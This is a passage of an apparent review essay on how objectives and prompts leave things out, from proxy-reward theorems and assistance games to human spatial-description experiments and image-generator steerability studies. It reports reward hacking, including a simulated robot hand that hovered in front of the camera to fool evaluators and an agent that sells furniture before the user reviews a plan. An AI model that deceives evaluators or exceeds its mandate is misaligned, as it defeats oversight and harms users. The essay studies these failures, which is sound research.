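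The squares in the ranking example cannot show an unlimited loss, so this example uses two attributes measured from their present levels. Their sum cannot exceed zero, and each contributes 1 − 2^(−s) to utility, where s is its level, so each further gain adds less and each further loss subtracts more. Utility starts at zero. A robot rewarded only for the first attribute raises it to 10 and pushes the second to −10. The first then contributes slightly less than 1 and the second −1,023. If every unit of both attributes were always worth the same, the exchange would have left utility unchanged. Diminishing returns are therefore central to the result, and they are common among things people care about.

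### Repairs within the model

If the robot has to keep every omitted attribute constant, and the proxy assigns the remaining attributes the same value as the person does, then any gain in the proxy is a real gain. This constraint is safe but can make the robot useless. In the ranking example, all the resources are in use at the start, so a robot that is not allowed to change diversity or well-being can do nothing.

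Alternatively, the person can keep revising the objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained from a small increase in that attribute, divided by the resources the increase uses. At the start, revenue and engagement have a sensitivity of 0.5, and diversity and well-being about 0.07. Rewarding the most sensitive attributes raises utility for a while, as long as the robot lowers other attributes only to free resources for the rewarded ones. The person has to step in by the time all four attributes reach 5, where their sensitivities are equal. If the robot may waste resources, the only safe policy is to switch it off at once.

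The two repairs work best together. Suppose the person first rewards revenue and diversity while the robot holds the other two attributes constant. Revenue and diversity both move to 5. The person then does the same with engagement and well-being, and utility reaches its maximum of 20, although neither objective mentioned more than two attributes. But to hold an attribute constant, the robot has to know it exists. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that this is hard when the omitted attributes are many and unknown.

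### How optimisation turns small errors into large ones

An objective can also mention everything and still be wrong about some of it. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study such objectives in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, crediting Neth with raising this criticism of the earlier model. In their simplest case, the world has a finite number of states, people rate each from 0 to 1, and training guarantees that the system's ratings are wrong for at most a given share of them. If people regard no state as perfect, a single wrong rating can lead to catastrophe, because the system may give the worst state a 1. If people regard ten states as perfect, it generally takes eleven wrong ratings. The risk is therefore lower when people would be fully satisfied with many outcomes.

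Cross and colleagues give the example of a railway junction with two switches. People value its four settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where the 0 is a crash. The system's ratings match the first three values, but it rates the crash 1. The probability of a crash then depends on how strongly the system optimises. In one version of their model, the probability of a state is proportional to p·e^(kg), where p is its probability beforehand, g is the system's rating and k is the optimising power. If all four settings are equally likely beforehand, the probability of a crash is 25% at k = 0, 70% at k = 10 and over 99.99% at k = 100. They prove that dangerous ratings can pass the training test, but the proof doesn't show how often training produces them.

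Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, connect the danger to how much information the designer gives the system. The designer's preferences determine a message to the system, and the message determines the proxy. As with prompts, the proxy cannot carry more information about the preferences than the message does. They prove that, under certain conditions, a highly capable agent with a fixed objective about outcomes needs an impractically long message to be safe. Under the same conditions, random behaviour is harmless. In their example, a coding agent at an electricity company that acted at random would struggle to get even one code change accepted. They also prove that limiting an agent's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable results.

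These results depend on their assumptions about the environment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that whether an incomplete specification is dangerous depends on the task and on what the system can do. A spell-checker, for example, needs no instruction to leave the power grid alone because it has no way to affect it.

### Incomplete contracts

People have long worked under specifications that leave things out. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares reward functions with contracts. A complete contract would state what a worker receives for every action in every circumstance, and economists and lawyers agree that such contracts are routinely impossible. The parties cannot foresee everything, and writing down all they can foresee costs too much. They also sometimes leave a term open on purpose because they expect to know more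 later. Some conditions cannot be described unambiguously or verified.

Users leave details out of prompts for much the same reasons.

Economists have also found that rewarding what is easy to measure draws effort away from work that is harder to measure, much as in the proxy theorem. If schools pay teachers according to test scores, teachers spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving. A fixed salary can work better, even though the school then sets pay without using the scores it has.

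Even so, contracts mostly work, because courts and customs read unwritten terms into them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a robot rewarded for carrying boxes across a room with a human mover doing the same job. If a vase stands in the way, the robot knocks it over because its reward function does not mention vases. The mover's contract doesn't mention them either, but the mover walks around the vase, knowing that breaking it could mean paying for it, losing the job or feeling ashamed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that a robust solution to alignment will need similar support from outside the reward function.

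They think the robot would have to work out what a particular community expects in a particular case, because the right action varies too much for a list of norms. Few people would care about the vase if the boxes held equipment that injured people urgently needed, but the injured people might care a great deal if they held the vase sacred. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the contract argument to language models, whose training text includes a great deal about what people expect of one another.

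Norms can fill a gap only where people agree. They rule out an armchair in front of the door, but they don't determine which wall this user wants the desk on.

### Systems that stay uncertain about the objective

Another answer is to stop treating the stated objective as final. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) suggests making agents aware that their designers have probably misspecified something. Assistance games turn this idea into a decision problem in which, as *Admissibility Alignment* (2026) summarises it, the system must choose a course of action with incomplete information about people's preferences. The system treats what people say and do as evidence about the real objective, so it does not assume that the vase is worthless just because nobody mentioned it.

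Suppose that walking around the vase takes the robot one minute, and that breaking a vase somebody values is as bad as losing 100 minutes. If there is a 2% chance that somebody values it, going straight ahead is as bad as losing 2 minutes on average, so the detour is better. If the robot can find out by asking, and asking takes half a minute, that is better still, because it then needs the detour only 2% of the time and spends an average of 0.52 minutes. A robot with a fixed reward for moving boxes has no reason to ask.

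Inferring preferences from behaviour has the same problem that Gabriel raises for revealed preferences, since many objectives fit the same evidence. The system also has to consider the right possibilities. If its model of the world does not distinguish a broken vase from an intact one, the system cannot be uncertain about which the owner prefers.

*Consequence-guided clarification* (2026) gives a rule for deciding when a question is worth asking. An engineering program designs parts that should flex as little as possible under load, but the user has left some quantities open. The program compares its candidate design with the best one known for each combination of values still possible. If the candidate flexes at most 5% more than the best known design in every case, the program accepts it. Otherwise, it considers asking the user. Similarly, a program that only lays out a bedroom would have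 no reason to ask whether the wardrobe is oak or pine. The rule needs a list of the open quantities, so it only covers gaps on that list.

In interactive systems, the timing of the check matters too. In specification alignment, as Terry and colleagues define it, the user states an outcome, checks the system's interpretation and refines it if necessary. For example, a coding assistant asked to "Write a TODO app" could reply that it will build one in JavaScript that lets users add and delete items. The system can show its interpretation before, during or after the work. Acting first saves time if the guess is right or the result is easy to edit. If actions are costly, dangerous or irreversible, Terry and colleagues say the user should be able to check the interpretation beforehand. *SPEAR* (2026) extends their scheme to agents, which plan and use tools on a user's behalf. *Deployment-Relevant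 Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) observes that tests that grade single responses miss a model's failure to resolve an ambiguous request.

### Where the comparison with prompting holds

A prompt and a reward function both leave things out, and the result depends on what fills the gap. A human mover fills it with shared norms, an image generator mostly with patterns from its training pictures, and an optimiser with whatever raises the score.

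Whether a system samples or optimises makes a large difference to what happens to an omitted attribute. If the prompt does not give the armchair's size, a generator tends to draw an armchair of typical size. That may be wrong for this user, but the generator's objective does not favour making the armchair as small as possible, as the objective of a program that maximises storage would. In the terms of Cross and colleagues, sampling from learned patterns is close to the case of zero optimising power, in which unusual states stay as rare as they were. The proxy theorem therefore does not describe ordinary image prompting. Marklund and colleagues make a related distinction between objectives based on outcomes and those based on the actions themselves, as when a system learns to imitate people. A generator trained only to reproduce captioned pictures is closer to imitation.

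Users can also check a picture before they rely on it, and a bad one wastes a little of their time. An agent working from an incomplete request may send an email or delete a file before the user looks. Code is also harder to check than a picture. Terry and colleagues note that no general procedure can establish whether an arbitrary program is correct.

Training by reward weakens the first difference. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes how developers train a reward model on human or AI feedback, as a stand-in for human preferences, then use it to fine-tune the main model. An image generator fine-tuned this way with a score for attractiveness no longer only imitates. It may produce more striking rooms with less plausible layouts if the score ignores layout. The size of this effect depends on how strongly the training optimizes for the score. Choosing the best of four pictures by such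 a score applies only slight pressure, while choosing the best of a million applies much more.

An objective that leaves things out can also undermine the user's inspection. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was trained with human feedback to grasp an object. It learned to hover between the camera and the object, so evaluators thought it was holding the object. A generator trained on ratings of single views could learn to produce bedrooms that look right only from the rated angle. This is a bigger problem for people using a text-to-3D system, who need the room to work from every side, than for people who want one picture.

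Agentic use weakens both differences. When a user asks an agent to "make the room feel as spacious as possible" and gives it access to a shop account, the request serves as an objective. The agent can try many options, keep whatever seems to increase the space, and sell the wardrobe before the user sees a plan.

Developers can also make an optimiser behave more like a sampler. Cross and colleagues recommend designs such as the quantilizer, which picks at random from, say, the best 10% of available actions instead of taking the best one. If one plan in 10,000 exploits a loophole, and all plans were equally likely to begin with, this quantilizer picks it at most once in 1,000 attempts, while a perfect optimiser would pick it every time.

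## Experiments on people describing space to other people

The human mover who walks around the vase still cannot guess which wall the customer wants the desk against. The customer has to describe the place, and the mover has to work out the position from the description. Psychologists have studied such exchanges since the 1960s, often by having one person describe an arrangement to a partner who cannot see it and has to reproduce it. The results are a useful baseline for generative models.

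### What spatial prepositions leave out

English has thousands of nouns for objects but few words for places. Kelleher and Costello, in *Applying Computational Models of Spatial Prepositions to Visually Situated Dialog*, put the number of spatial prepositions at just over 80, not counting compounds such as "right next to". Landau and Jackendoff (1993), in *"What" and "where" in spatial language and spatial cognition*, argued that nouns also convey more geometry than prepositions do. A noun such as "armchair" conveys a detailed shape, with axes, surfaces, hollows and parts. A preposition leaves out nearly all of that detail and reflects little more than the armchair's main axes. It expresses relations such as containment, contact, relative distance and relative direction, mostly without any measurement. "Near the desk" can describe the position of an armchair or a wardrobe, and still applies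 if either moves by half a metre.

Landau and Jackendoff offer two explanations. One is that languages tend to drop geometric detail, for objects as well as places. The other is that the mind may represent what an object is in more detail than where it is, and language reflects the difference. If the second is right, some of a user's difficulty begins before they look for words, because their idea of the desk's position is coarse.

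Prepositions can also convey how objects function together, which coordinates do not. Coventry, Prat-Sala and Richards (2001) asked people to rate how well sentences described pictures, such as one of a person holding an umbrella. Ratings for "over" and "under" depended strongly on whether the umbrella was shielding the person, while ratings for "above" and "below" depended more on geometry. Someone who asks for a lamp over the desk may therefore want the lamp to light the desk.

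### How far "above" and "near" reach

In 1996, Logan and Sadler measured the meaning of several prepositions in experiments that Kelleher and Costello describe. Participants saw an O in the middle of an invisible seven-by-seven grid and an X in one of the other 48 cells. They rated sentences such as "the X is above the O" from 1 (bad) to 9 (good). The ratings for "above" formed three regions: a good one around the vertical line through the O, an acceptable one on either side, and a bad one. Acceptability fell towards zero as the X approached the O's level. Of the 48 cells, 21 are higher than the O and only three are directly above it, so a listener who includes the acceptable region has many cells to choose from.

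"Near" has no clear boundary. Ratings fell as the X moved away but stayed above the minimum even at the far ends of the grid. The distance the word covers also depends on the objects, so "near the building" takes in a larger area than "near the apple". Other objects in the scene can change whether the word applies. In Kelleher and Costello's example, a blue box counts as near a black one until a third box appears right beside the black one, although the first two have not moved.

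They also suspect that people accept "above" as listeners in places where they would not use it as speakers. A speaker may mean directly above, while the listener allows for anything higher. A picture with the lamp well off to one side could then satisfy the prompt without being what the user meant.

Hayward and Tarr (1995), in *Spatial language and spatial representation*, compared how people describe the positions of objects with how they remember them. Participants used spatial terms most often, and rated them most applicable, when two objects were aligned vertically or horizontally. In another experiment, which Musca (2007) summarises, participants saw a pair of objects, did a distracting task and then clicked where one had been. They were most accurate for the same aligned positions. Describing the arrangement in words beforehand did not affect their accuracy.

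This fits the idea that spatial language follows the structure of spatial memory. But the clicks also recorded distances, which the word "above" leaves out. People remember more about a position than a preposition conveys, and they can show the rest by pointing. They remember diagonal positions less well, so a user who wants the armchair somewhere between the desk and the door may neither remember nor describe the position precisely.

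### Two readings of "left of the chair"

Suppose a chair faces a speaker who asks for a lamp to the left of the chair. The lamp could go on the speaker's left or on the left of someone sitting in the chair, which is the speaker's right.

The two readings use different frames of reference. In *A framework for work on frames of reference*, Shusterman and Li define these as coordinate axes for describing a space and the relationships within it. In *Perspective in spatial descriptions*, Taylor and Tversky list three kinds that theorists distinguish. A viewer-centred frame takes its directions from an observer, an object-centred frame from an object with a front and back, and an environment-centred frame from the surroundings. "West of the chair" is environment-centred, so it means the same thing wherever the speaker stands. Kelleher and Costello note that English has all three frames but that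 many languages organise space differently.

The ambiguity remains in a view from above. In the bedroom plan, the headboard is against the top wall, so a person lying on their back has their left hand on the right side of the picture. A half-metre-wide bedside table "to the left of the bed" could fill the gap between the bed and the left wall, or it could stand to the right of the bed in the picture. The listener has only two options, but choosing the wrong one misplaces the table by 2.1 metres, a far larger error than rounding a measurement to the nearest five centimetres would cause.

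### How partners agree on descriptions

People resolve many such ambiguities by talking. In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) gave two students, separated by a screen, the same 12 abstract figures, each made from the seven shapes of a tangram puzzle. One student, the director, had the figures in a set order, and the other had to arrange theirs to match. Eight pairs each did this six times, with a new random order each time.

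On the first trial, directors used an average of 41 words per figure, spread over 3.7 turns. By the sixth, they needed eight words and about one turn. One director began with "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front" and ended with "the ice skater". The pairs made errors on only 2% of placements.

Directors had to convey the same amount of information in all six trials, since picking out one order of 12 known figures always takes about 29 bits. They used about 490 words in the first trial and under 100 in the last, because by then the partners had agreed what to call the figures.

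Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs contrast this process with what they call the literary model of reference, in which a speaker composes a phrase as if for a distant reader, who must understand it without further help. In conversation, the first attempt is often only a proposal, which the partner can accept, question or finish. On the first trial, 18% of placements needed only a single description and a simple "okay", compared with 84% on the last. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs also report an earlier finding by Krauss and Weinheimer that speakers shortened their descriptions over time only if the listener could reply.

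A first prompt is close to the literary model, so users have to write the 41-word version. Speakers in the experiment also had an easier task, because the matcher already had the 12 figures and only had to pick the right one. "The ice skater" was enough for that, but nobody could draw the figure from those three words.

### When partners have different maps

In the Map Task, each partner had a map of labelled landmarks that the other could not see. The Human Communication Research Centre (HCRC) recorded 128 of these dialogues with 64 students at the University of Glasgow. One map showed a route, and its holder had to guide the other person in drawing it. The partners knew that the maps differed but had to discover how. Researchers can score the result by laying a grid of one-centimetre squares over the maps and counting the squares between the two routes.

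Li, Gatt and Poesio (2025), in *Grounded Misunderstandings in Asymmetric Dialogue*, used the recordings to measure how often partners had different landmarks in mind without realising it. They had the language model GPT-5 label about 13,000 references with the landmark the speaker meant and the one the listener understood. Only 1.8% of the references were misunderstood. The rate was 0.2% for landmarks that were identical on both maps and 12% for landmarks that appeared twice on the guide's map but only once on the follower's.

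In one such dialogue, the guide meant the lower of two "vast meadows", but the follower's map showed only the upper one. The follower asked whether the guide meant a vast meadow, and the guide said yes, so both thought they were talking about the same place. They began to notice the difference when the follower mentioned the landmarks next to the meadow on the follower's map.

A manual check of 504 references found at least one labelling error in 5.6% of them, which is higher than the overall rate of misunderstanding. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but labelling errors alone are unlikely to explain a gap as wide as the one between 0.2% and 12%. The labels also cover only landmarks, not the path between them, so a low rate of misunderstanding does not mean that followers drew the route accurately.

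The same misunderstanding can occur between a user and an image generator. If a user imagines a room with one window and asks for an armchair beside "the window", the model may match every word of the prompt but draw two windows and put the armchair beside the wrong one.

### Instructions without feedback

In *Speaking while monitoring addressees for understanding*, Clark and Krych (2004) tested how much of this success depends on the listener's reactions. A director had a finished model of six to eight large Lego blocks and told a builder how to copy it. In 14 pairs, the director could see the builder's blocks. In another 14, a low barrier hid them, but the partners could still talk freely. Ten more directors recorded instructions on tape for builders who came in later. These directors could study the model for as long as they liked before speaking, and the builders could stop and rewind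 the tape.

| Instructions | Models with an error | Average time per model |
|---|---|---|
| Live, with the blocks visible | 3.6% | 90 seconds |
| Live, with the blocks hidden | 5% | 194 seconds |
| On tape | 39% | 274 seconds to describe, 245 to build |

Pairs made few errors when the director could talk to the builder, and they took half as long when the director could see the blocks. Builders in view often answered without speaking, by holding a block over the spot where they thought it belonged and waiting. Directors changed their instructions mid-sentence in response. Seeing each other's faces made no measurable difference.

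The taped instructions varied widely in quality. The best taped pair did only as well as the worst pair who could talk, and one builder working from a tape got all ten models wrong. Clark and Krych gave the same tape to a second builder, who got nine wrong, so the fault was mostly in the instructions. The directors could have described exact positions in English, because Lego blocks fit together only at fixed studs, which people can count, but they did not notice when their descriptions were inadequate.

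Writing a prompt is like recording instructions on tape, because the user finishes the description before the model draws anything. Unlike the taped directors, the user then sees the result and can try again, but this is slower than correcting one block before the next goes on top of it.

### Rebuilding a picture from messages

The game in *CoDraw* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2017) is closer to image generation. A "Teller" sees a clip-art scene of children in a park, usually made up of six or seven pieces, and sends written messages to a "Drawer", who drags pieces onto an empty canvas. Each piece can go anywhere, in one of three sizes, facing left or right. The Teller can look at the Drawer's canvas once. Kim and colleagues collected 9,993 of these dialogues, which typically took seven rounds of messages and six minutes.

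Pairs of people scored an average of 4.17 out of 5 for the similarity of the two scenes. The score depends fairly little on exact positions. A piece of the wrong size loses a whole point, while one off by a tenth of the canvas width loses only a tenth of a point, as long as it stays on the same side of its neighbours. The points are averaged over the pieces in the scene. A high score therefore means the right pieces ended up in roughly the right places.

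The Tellers' messages show how people get around coarse prepositions. One Teller placed a bear with its "chest on horizon", which fixes its height on the page without a number, and its "paw almost touching right side of screen". Another put a balloon "two finger spaces to right of helicopter". The Tellers relied on nouns for detail, using a paw, a propeller or the horizon as a reference point.

Size was easy to state because the only options were "small", "medium" and "large". A real armchair can have any width, and calling it "large" does not specify its size relative to the bed. The tangram figures and Map Task landmarks also came in fixed sizes, so these experiments provide much more evidence about how people describe position than about how they describe scale.

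### When words do convey exact layouts

People can convey an exact arrangement in words if they share a system for it. Chess players, for example, have long played by post. They identify each of the 64 squares by a letter and a number, so neither player has to interpret a phrase like "near the king".

Ordinary speakers adopt similar methods when the task allows it. In *Emergence of compositional abstractions in human*, a study of collaborative building, an "Architect" tells a "Builder" how to reproduce two towers, each made of four domino-shaped blocks. Early messages describe the blocks one at a time and count positions, as in "one spot from left". By the final repetitions, the Architect describes a whole tower in one phrase, such as "long C 3 spots to right", where "long C" names the tower's shape and the rest gives its position.

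Training can also make up for some of the missing feedback. Clark and Krych note that readers seem to understand newspaper reporters and novelists, who get no immediate reaction from them. They suggest that such writers have learned to write and revise in ways that prevent misunderstanding. The directors in their experiment were students speaking off the cuff, so people with more practice, such as architects or surveyors, might record instructions that lead to an error rate below 39%.

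Numerical directions work only if the speaker and listener share a starting point, however. In one Map Task dialogue, the guide mistook the end of the route for its beginning and insisted on directions such as "thirty degrees up the way" and "two inches to your left". The misunderstanding lasted for nearly half the conversation, and Li and colleagues think the guide prolonged it by preferring angles and distances to landmarks. A listener can check their position against a landmark, but can follow an angle or distance from the wrong place without noticing the error.

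English can therefore describe space more exactly than the coarse prepositions people usually use. But an exact description, such as the five coded lines for the bedroom, takes measurements and an agreed convention, and most people describing a room have neither ready.

### Human listeners and trained models

CoDraw also allows a direct comparison of human and machine listeners. Kim and colleagues replayed the Tellers' recorded messages to new human Drawers, who could not get answers to their questions, and to a neural network trained on other dialogues from the game.

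| Messages | Drawer | Score out of 5 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live | Person | 4.17 | 0.83 |
| Replayed | Person | 3.83 | 1.17 |
| Replayed | Neural network | 3.39 | 1.61 |

Given the same messages, people lost almost three-quarters as many points as the network did, so most of the network's shortfall was not specific to machines. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the network, which had to choose from all 58 pieces of clip art, while people chose from 20 that included every piece they needed. The replay condition was also easier than true one-way instruction, because the messages included answers to an earlier Drawer's questions.

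That network learned from people giving drawing instructions, but image generators learn mostly from captions, and caption writers have no reason to make a picture reproducible. Experiments with people cannot establish where such a model puts an object that is "above" another, whose left it uses for "left of the chair", or whether it treats "half an inch" as a distance at all.

Tversky (1991) argues in *Spatial mental models* that people who hear route directions build a model of the place described. This helps them when they can't follow the directions exactly, for example because of a "No Left Turn" sign where they expected to turn. GPT-5 did worse at something similar when it labelled the Map Task dialogue that involved the mistaken starting point. It was given both maps, and Li and colleagues think this is partly why it treated the contradictions as noise instead of as evidence that the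 partners were in different places.

A generator can also outperform a human listener. A mover who hears twenty numbers will probably forget some of them, while a generator trained on captions with coordinates can use them all at once. Human failures are a better guide to a generator's failures when the description is in everyday words, because the listener then lacks information that a better memory would not supply.

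## Experiments in which users try to reproduce a target

In CoDraw, researchers could score each copy of a scene because they had the original. In ordinary prompting, researchers have no original to compare a picture with. Suppose a user types "a bedroom with a desk" and keeps the third picture. It may match what the user had in mind, or the user may have given up or changed their mind on seeing it.

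Researchers can ask users how well the result matches their idea. In *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), 128 participants each decided on a design, generated an image of it and filled in a questionnaire on how well the two matched. The goals were the participants' own, but nobody else could check the answers. People who adjust their goal to fit the picture will also report a good match.

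Other researchers show users a picture and ask them to reproduce it with prompts. Because the goal is known, outsiders can judge the result, and many people can attempt the same picture with different models. The drawback is that users no longer choose the goal themselves.

### Producibility and steerability

When a user fails to reproduce a picture, they may have prompted badly, or the model may be unable to draw it. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, separate these causes by distinguishing producibility from steerability. Producibility is the range and quality of outputs a model can generate, and steerability is how well users can get the best of those outputs.

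Let r be a function that rates every possible picture by how well it serves the user's purpose. Let r_all be the highest rating any picture could get, r_model the highest among the pictures this model can generate, and r_user the rating of the picture the user ends up with. The total shortfall is r_all − r_user. Adding and subtracting r_model splits it in two:

r_all − r_user = (r_all − r_model) + (r_model − r_user)

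The producibility gap is r_all − r_model, and the steerability gap is r_model − r_user. Suppose the ideal picture of the bedroom rates 10 (r_all), the best one the model can draw rates 9 (r_model), and the one the user gets rates 4 (r_user). The producibility gap is 1 and the steerability gap is 5, so a better way of controlling the model would help this user much more than a model that draws better.

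A small steerability gap means little by itself. A model that always returned the same picture would have a gap of zero, because every user would get the best picture it could produce.

To measure the steerability gap alone, Vafa and colleagues take the target from the model that the user will prompt. If the target were a photograph, a poor copy might only mean that the model cannot draw such a scene. They define a picture's rating as the negative of its distance from the target, as judged by people. The target has a distance of zero from itself, and the model has already produced it, so r_all and r_model are both zero. The producibility gap is therefore zero, and the steerability gap is the distance between the target and the user's picture.

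### Ten image models and 554 targets

Vafa and colleagues tested ten image generators, including OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3, four versions of Stable Diffusion and two of Flux. They created each target image by giving a model a random caption from PixelProse, a collection of detailed image descriptions. A participant then saw the image but not the caption, and had five attempts to prompt the same model to reproduce it, seeing each result before trying again. In the March 2025 preprint, 277 participants worked on 554 targets and generated 2,770 images.

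Other participants rated how satisfied they would be with each copy if they had been trying to make the target. They were dissatisfied with 60% of the copies, very dissatisfied with 27% and very satisfied with 10%. DALL-E 2's copies got the lowest similarity ratings and Photon-flash's the highest, but the models did not differ much. Larger versions of a model did only slightly better than smaller ones.

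Revising helped a little. Judges found the fifth picture closer to the target than the first in 62% of cases, where 50% would mean no improvement. The rate ranged from 51% for Stable Diffusion 3 Large to 74% for Photon-flash.

In the abstract of the version published at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, Vafa and colleagues still conclude that all the models perform poorly on steerability, but they do not repeat these rates.

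Vafa and colleagues generated each target from a caption and random starting noise, so a text that could produce the target with the same noise already existed. The participants' failures therefore do not show that English could not specify these pictures to these models. Participants had to find words that worked as well as the caption, without knowing the noise.

### Poor descriptions and disobedient models

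To distinguish poor descriptions from models' failures to follow the prompt, Vafa and colleagues showed judges a participant's prompt, the target and the picture the prompt had produced, and asked which picture the prompt described better. They call the share of cases in which judges chose the target "prompt-output misalignment".

Suppose the target shows a desk against the right-hand wall. If the participant writes that the desk is on the right and the model puts it on the left, the prompt describes the target better than the generated picture, so the model is at fault. If the participant writes only "a bedroom with a desk" and the model puts the desk on the left, the prompt fits both pictures, so the description is at fault. If the participant mistakes the desk for a table and the model draws a table, the prompt describes the generated picture better than the target.

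On average, judges said the target fit the prompt better than the generated picture 54% of the time on the first attempt and 62% on the fifth. Vafa and colleagues take these rates as evidence that models often fail to produce what a prompt describes, even when they are able to. But 0% is the wrong baseline, because judges choose almost at random when a vague prompt fits both pictures equally well. If users leave a lot out, the target could win near 50% of the time even when the model follows every prompt perfectly.

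The figures for single models have standard errors of about five to seven percentage points. If those errors are independent, the average over ten models has a standard error of about two points. The 54% could then be due to chance, but the 62% is well above chance. By the fifth attempt, some participants were describing their target well enough to reveal the model's failures to follow the prompt. DALL-E 3 was an exception, going from 56% on the first attempt to 52% on the fifth.

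The measure shows that models contributed to the failures, but not how much they contributed relative to the prompts. A prompt can describe the target better than it describes the result and still omit most of the target's layout.

### How much of the improvement was luck

Someone who makes five attempts will usually do better on one of them than on the first, even if they learn nothing. If the scores were random draws from a bell curve, the best of five would average 1.16 standard deviations above the first.

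Participants' best pictures scored 23% higher than their first ones on DreamSim, an automatic measure designed to match human judgements of similarity. To find out how much of this improvement came from learning, Vafa and colleagues took 100 first prompts and asked the language model GPT-4o to write more detailed variations, without showing it the target or any generated picture. They then ran the variations through the image generators and kept the best result for each target.

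The blind procedure achieved 52% of the participants' improvement when it made as many rewrites as they had, and 87% when it made 20. Each new picture started from new random noise, so resubmitting the same prompt unchanged would have produced some of this gain.

The remaining 48% is a rough estimate of what participants gained by looking at the target and the pictures. This estimate may be too low, because GPT-4o may write prompts that suit image generators better than the participants' own. GPT-4o's share would then reflect some skill as well as luck.

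### Choosing among pictures

Vafa and colleagues also tested a version in which participants chose between pictures instead of rewriting their prompts. Participants began with a written prompt, as before. In each later round, the system showed two variations of the current picture, and participants chose one of them or kept the current picture.

The variations came from changing the random noise from which the model starts. If z is the noise behind the current picture and ε is fresh noise, the new starting point is

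z′ = ((1 − s)z + sε) / √((1 − s)² + s²)

The denominator keeps the noise at its usual strength, and s sets the size of the change. The correlation between the old and new noise is 0.99 at s = 0.1 and 0.71 at s = 0.5. At s = 1, none of the old noise remains.

In one version of the system, reinforcement learning determined how large a change to offer in each round. The training used 60,000 sessions with simulated users, who always picked the picture most similar to their target. The trained system had no access to the target when real people used it.

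The experiment had 500 participants and used Stable Diffusion 1.4, an older, smaller model whose internal noise the researchers could edit. Some targets came from PixelProse captions, and others showed geometric tile patterns, which are hard to describe.

| Method after the first prompt | Gain in similarity, PixelProse | Last picture better than first, PixelProse | Gain in similarity, tiles | Last picture better than first, tiles |
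|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the prompt | 0.025 | 54.7% | 0.029 | 56.2% |
| Choosing among variations | 0.040 | 62.0% | 0.053 | 66.8% |
| Choosing, with trained variations | 0.053 | 74.2% | 0.072 | 70.7% |

Choosing among variations improved results 1.6 to 1.8 times as much as rewriting the prompt, and more than twice as much once the system was trained to select which variations to offer. The NeurIPS abstract attributes the doubling to "simple image-based steering mechanisms" and does not mention the training.

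Four choices among three options convey at most 6.3 bits, far less than a rewritten prompt can. Participants still did better by choosing than by rewriting, probably because they could recognise a closer picture more easily than they could say what was wrong with the current one. Their choices also affected the noise, which no prompt can describe.

The comparison favours choosing in one respect, though, because participants who chose could keep a good picture, while those who rewrote their prompts got a new one each time and only the last counted. In ordinary use, people rewriting their prompts would keep the best of the five pictures.

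### Reproducing a headline

Vafa and colleagues ran a smaller version with five language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They had each model rewrite news headlines in a particular style and used the results as targets. The 62 participants saw the original headline and the target, and had five attempts to write instructions that would turn the original into the target. Participants could not use words that appeared only in the target, so that they couldn't tell the model to repeat it.

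Judges were very satisfied with 18% of the results. In 47% of comparisons, with a standard error of three points, they found the fifth headline closer to the target than the first, so revising the instructions did not measurably help.

In one session, the original title was "What James Gandolfini's Son Learned Last Night". The target described Michael Gandolfini as the progeny of a "Sopranos" icon and introduced a critical analysis of his artistic evolution. The participant could not write "Sopranos", so they asked the model to highlight the artist's high-pitched voice. The model produced "High Notes of Heredity", with a subtitle about a scientific investigation.

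Such failures come partly from the ban on words. Someone who knows exactly which headline they want can normally type it without using a model. They can't do this with a picture, because the prompt is text and the output is an image. The headline task is closer to asking for a tone or angle without having the sentence in mind, and the low scores suggest that people find this hard too.

### Users of DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3

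Developers often improve a model without changing the text box where users write prompts. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) asked how much of the benefit comes from the new model and how much from users writing different prompts for it, in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*.

In a December 2023 experiment, each participant tried to reproduce one of 15 target pictures using one of three randomly assigned systems: DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with GPT-4 rewriting the prompts out of their view. Participants did not know which system they had. They had to submit at least ten prompts within 25 minutes, and those whose best picture ranked in the top fifth earned a bonus of twice the basic pay. The analysis covers 1,893 people.

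Jahani and colleagues generated ten pictures from every prompt and averaged their similarity to the target, which removes most of the random variation between pictures. They measured similarity with CLIP, a neural network that converts pictures into vectors so that similar pictures get similar vectors. Participants using DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 higher than those using DALL-E 2, a fairly small difference (0.19 standard deviations), and wrote prompts that were 24% longer.

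To find how much of the gain came from the model and how much from the prompts, the researchers ran each group's prompts on the other group's model. The table shows the images' similarity to the target, relative to images made from DALL-E 2 users' prompts on DALL-E 2.

| Who wrote the prompts | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 users | 0 | +0.0084 |
| DALL-E 3 users | +0.0020 | +0.0164 |

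Running the prompts written for DALL-E 2 on DALL-E 3 produced 51% of the gain. Almost all the rest, which the abstract gives as 49%, came from prompts written by people who had seen what DALL-E 3 could do. Those prompts had no detectable advantage when run on DALL-E 2.

The split between prompts and model depends on which is changed first, and either order is valid. If the prompts change first, they add 0.0020 on the old model, and the new model then adds 0.0144, or 88% of the total. Most of what Jahani and colleagues attribute to prompting is a joint effect, which appears only when users give more detail to a model that can use it. DALL-E 2 users who left details out may have lost little, because their model would not have rendered many of them.

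Jahani and colleagues also propose a formula for how users respond to a better model. The quality of the result is Q = 1 − e^(−θsx), where θ is the model's capacity, s the user's skill and x the effort spent on prompts. If each unit of effort costs k, the user does best to spend

x* = ln(θs/k) / (θs)

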